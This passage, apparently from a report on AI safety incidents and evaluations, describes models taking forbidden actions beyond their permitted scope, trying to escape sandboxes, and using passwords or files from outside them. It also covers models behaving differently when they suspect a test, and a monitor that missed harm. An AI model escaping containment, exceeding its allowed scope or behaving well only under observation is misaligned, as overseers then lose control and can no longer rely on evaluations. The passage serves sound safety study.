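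The monitor saw the same tool outputs in both cases. It did worse with the reasoning because that reasoning came from the agent it was checking and contained the agent's mistake. However, hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution. The internal research model's actions didn't trigger an alarm, and the same monitor caught the incident only because the model had written down the harm it noticed.

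A model can also identify a source as false and keep using it, as the Qwen models did with Nik Khah's lying scorekeeper. Mythos 5's answers about the real maintainer suggest a similar failure, in which a model judges correctly when answering one question but doesn't apply that judgment to its next decision.

### Results for newer models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare Mythos 5 with later models. In one, the model could finish only by going outside the exercise's permitted scope. In another, it had to go outside its sandbox to finish an ordinary programming task.

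| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs in which it tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the first test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that the environment was simulated. They were right, which makes the figures hard to interpret. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment.

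The improvement has continued in some respects, but results depend heavily on the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. In the earlier test, Mythos 5.1 had never tried to leave.

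Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which according to Help Net Security makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Järviniemi and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Opus 5.5. It didn't attack in their experiment, but they think this may be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of scenarios and always behaves well in those. If it leaves the sandbox in 3.1% of all scenarios, it does so in about 15% of the ones it takes to be real. If suspicion instead makes the model treat the scenario as a puzzle, as Gemini sometimes did, its rate in real use could be lower than 3.1%.
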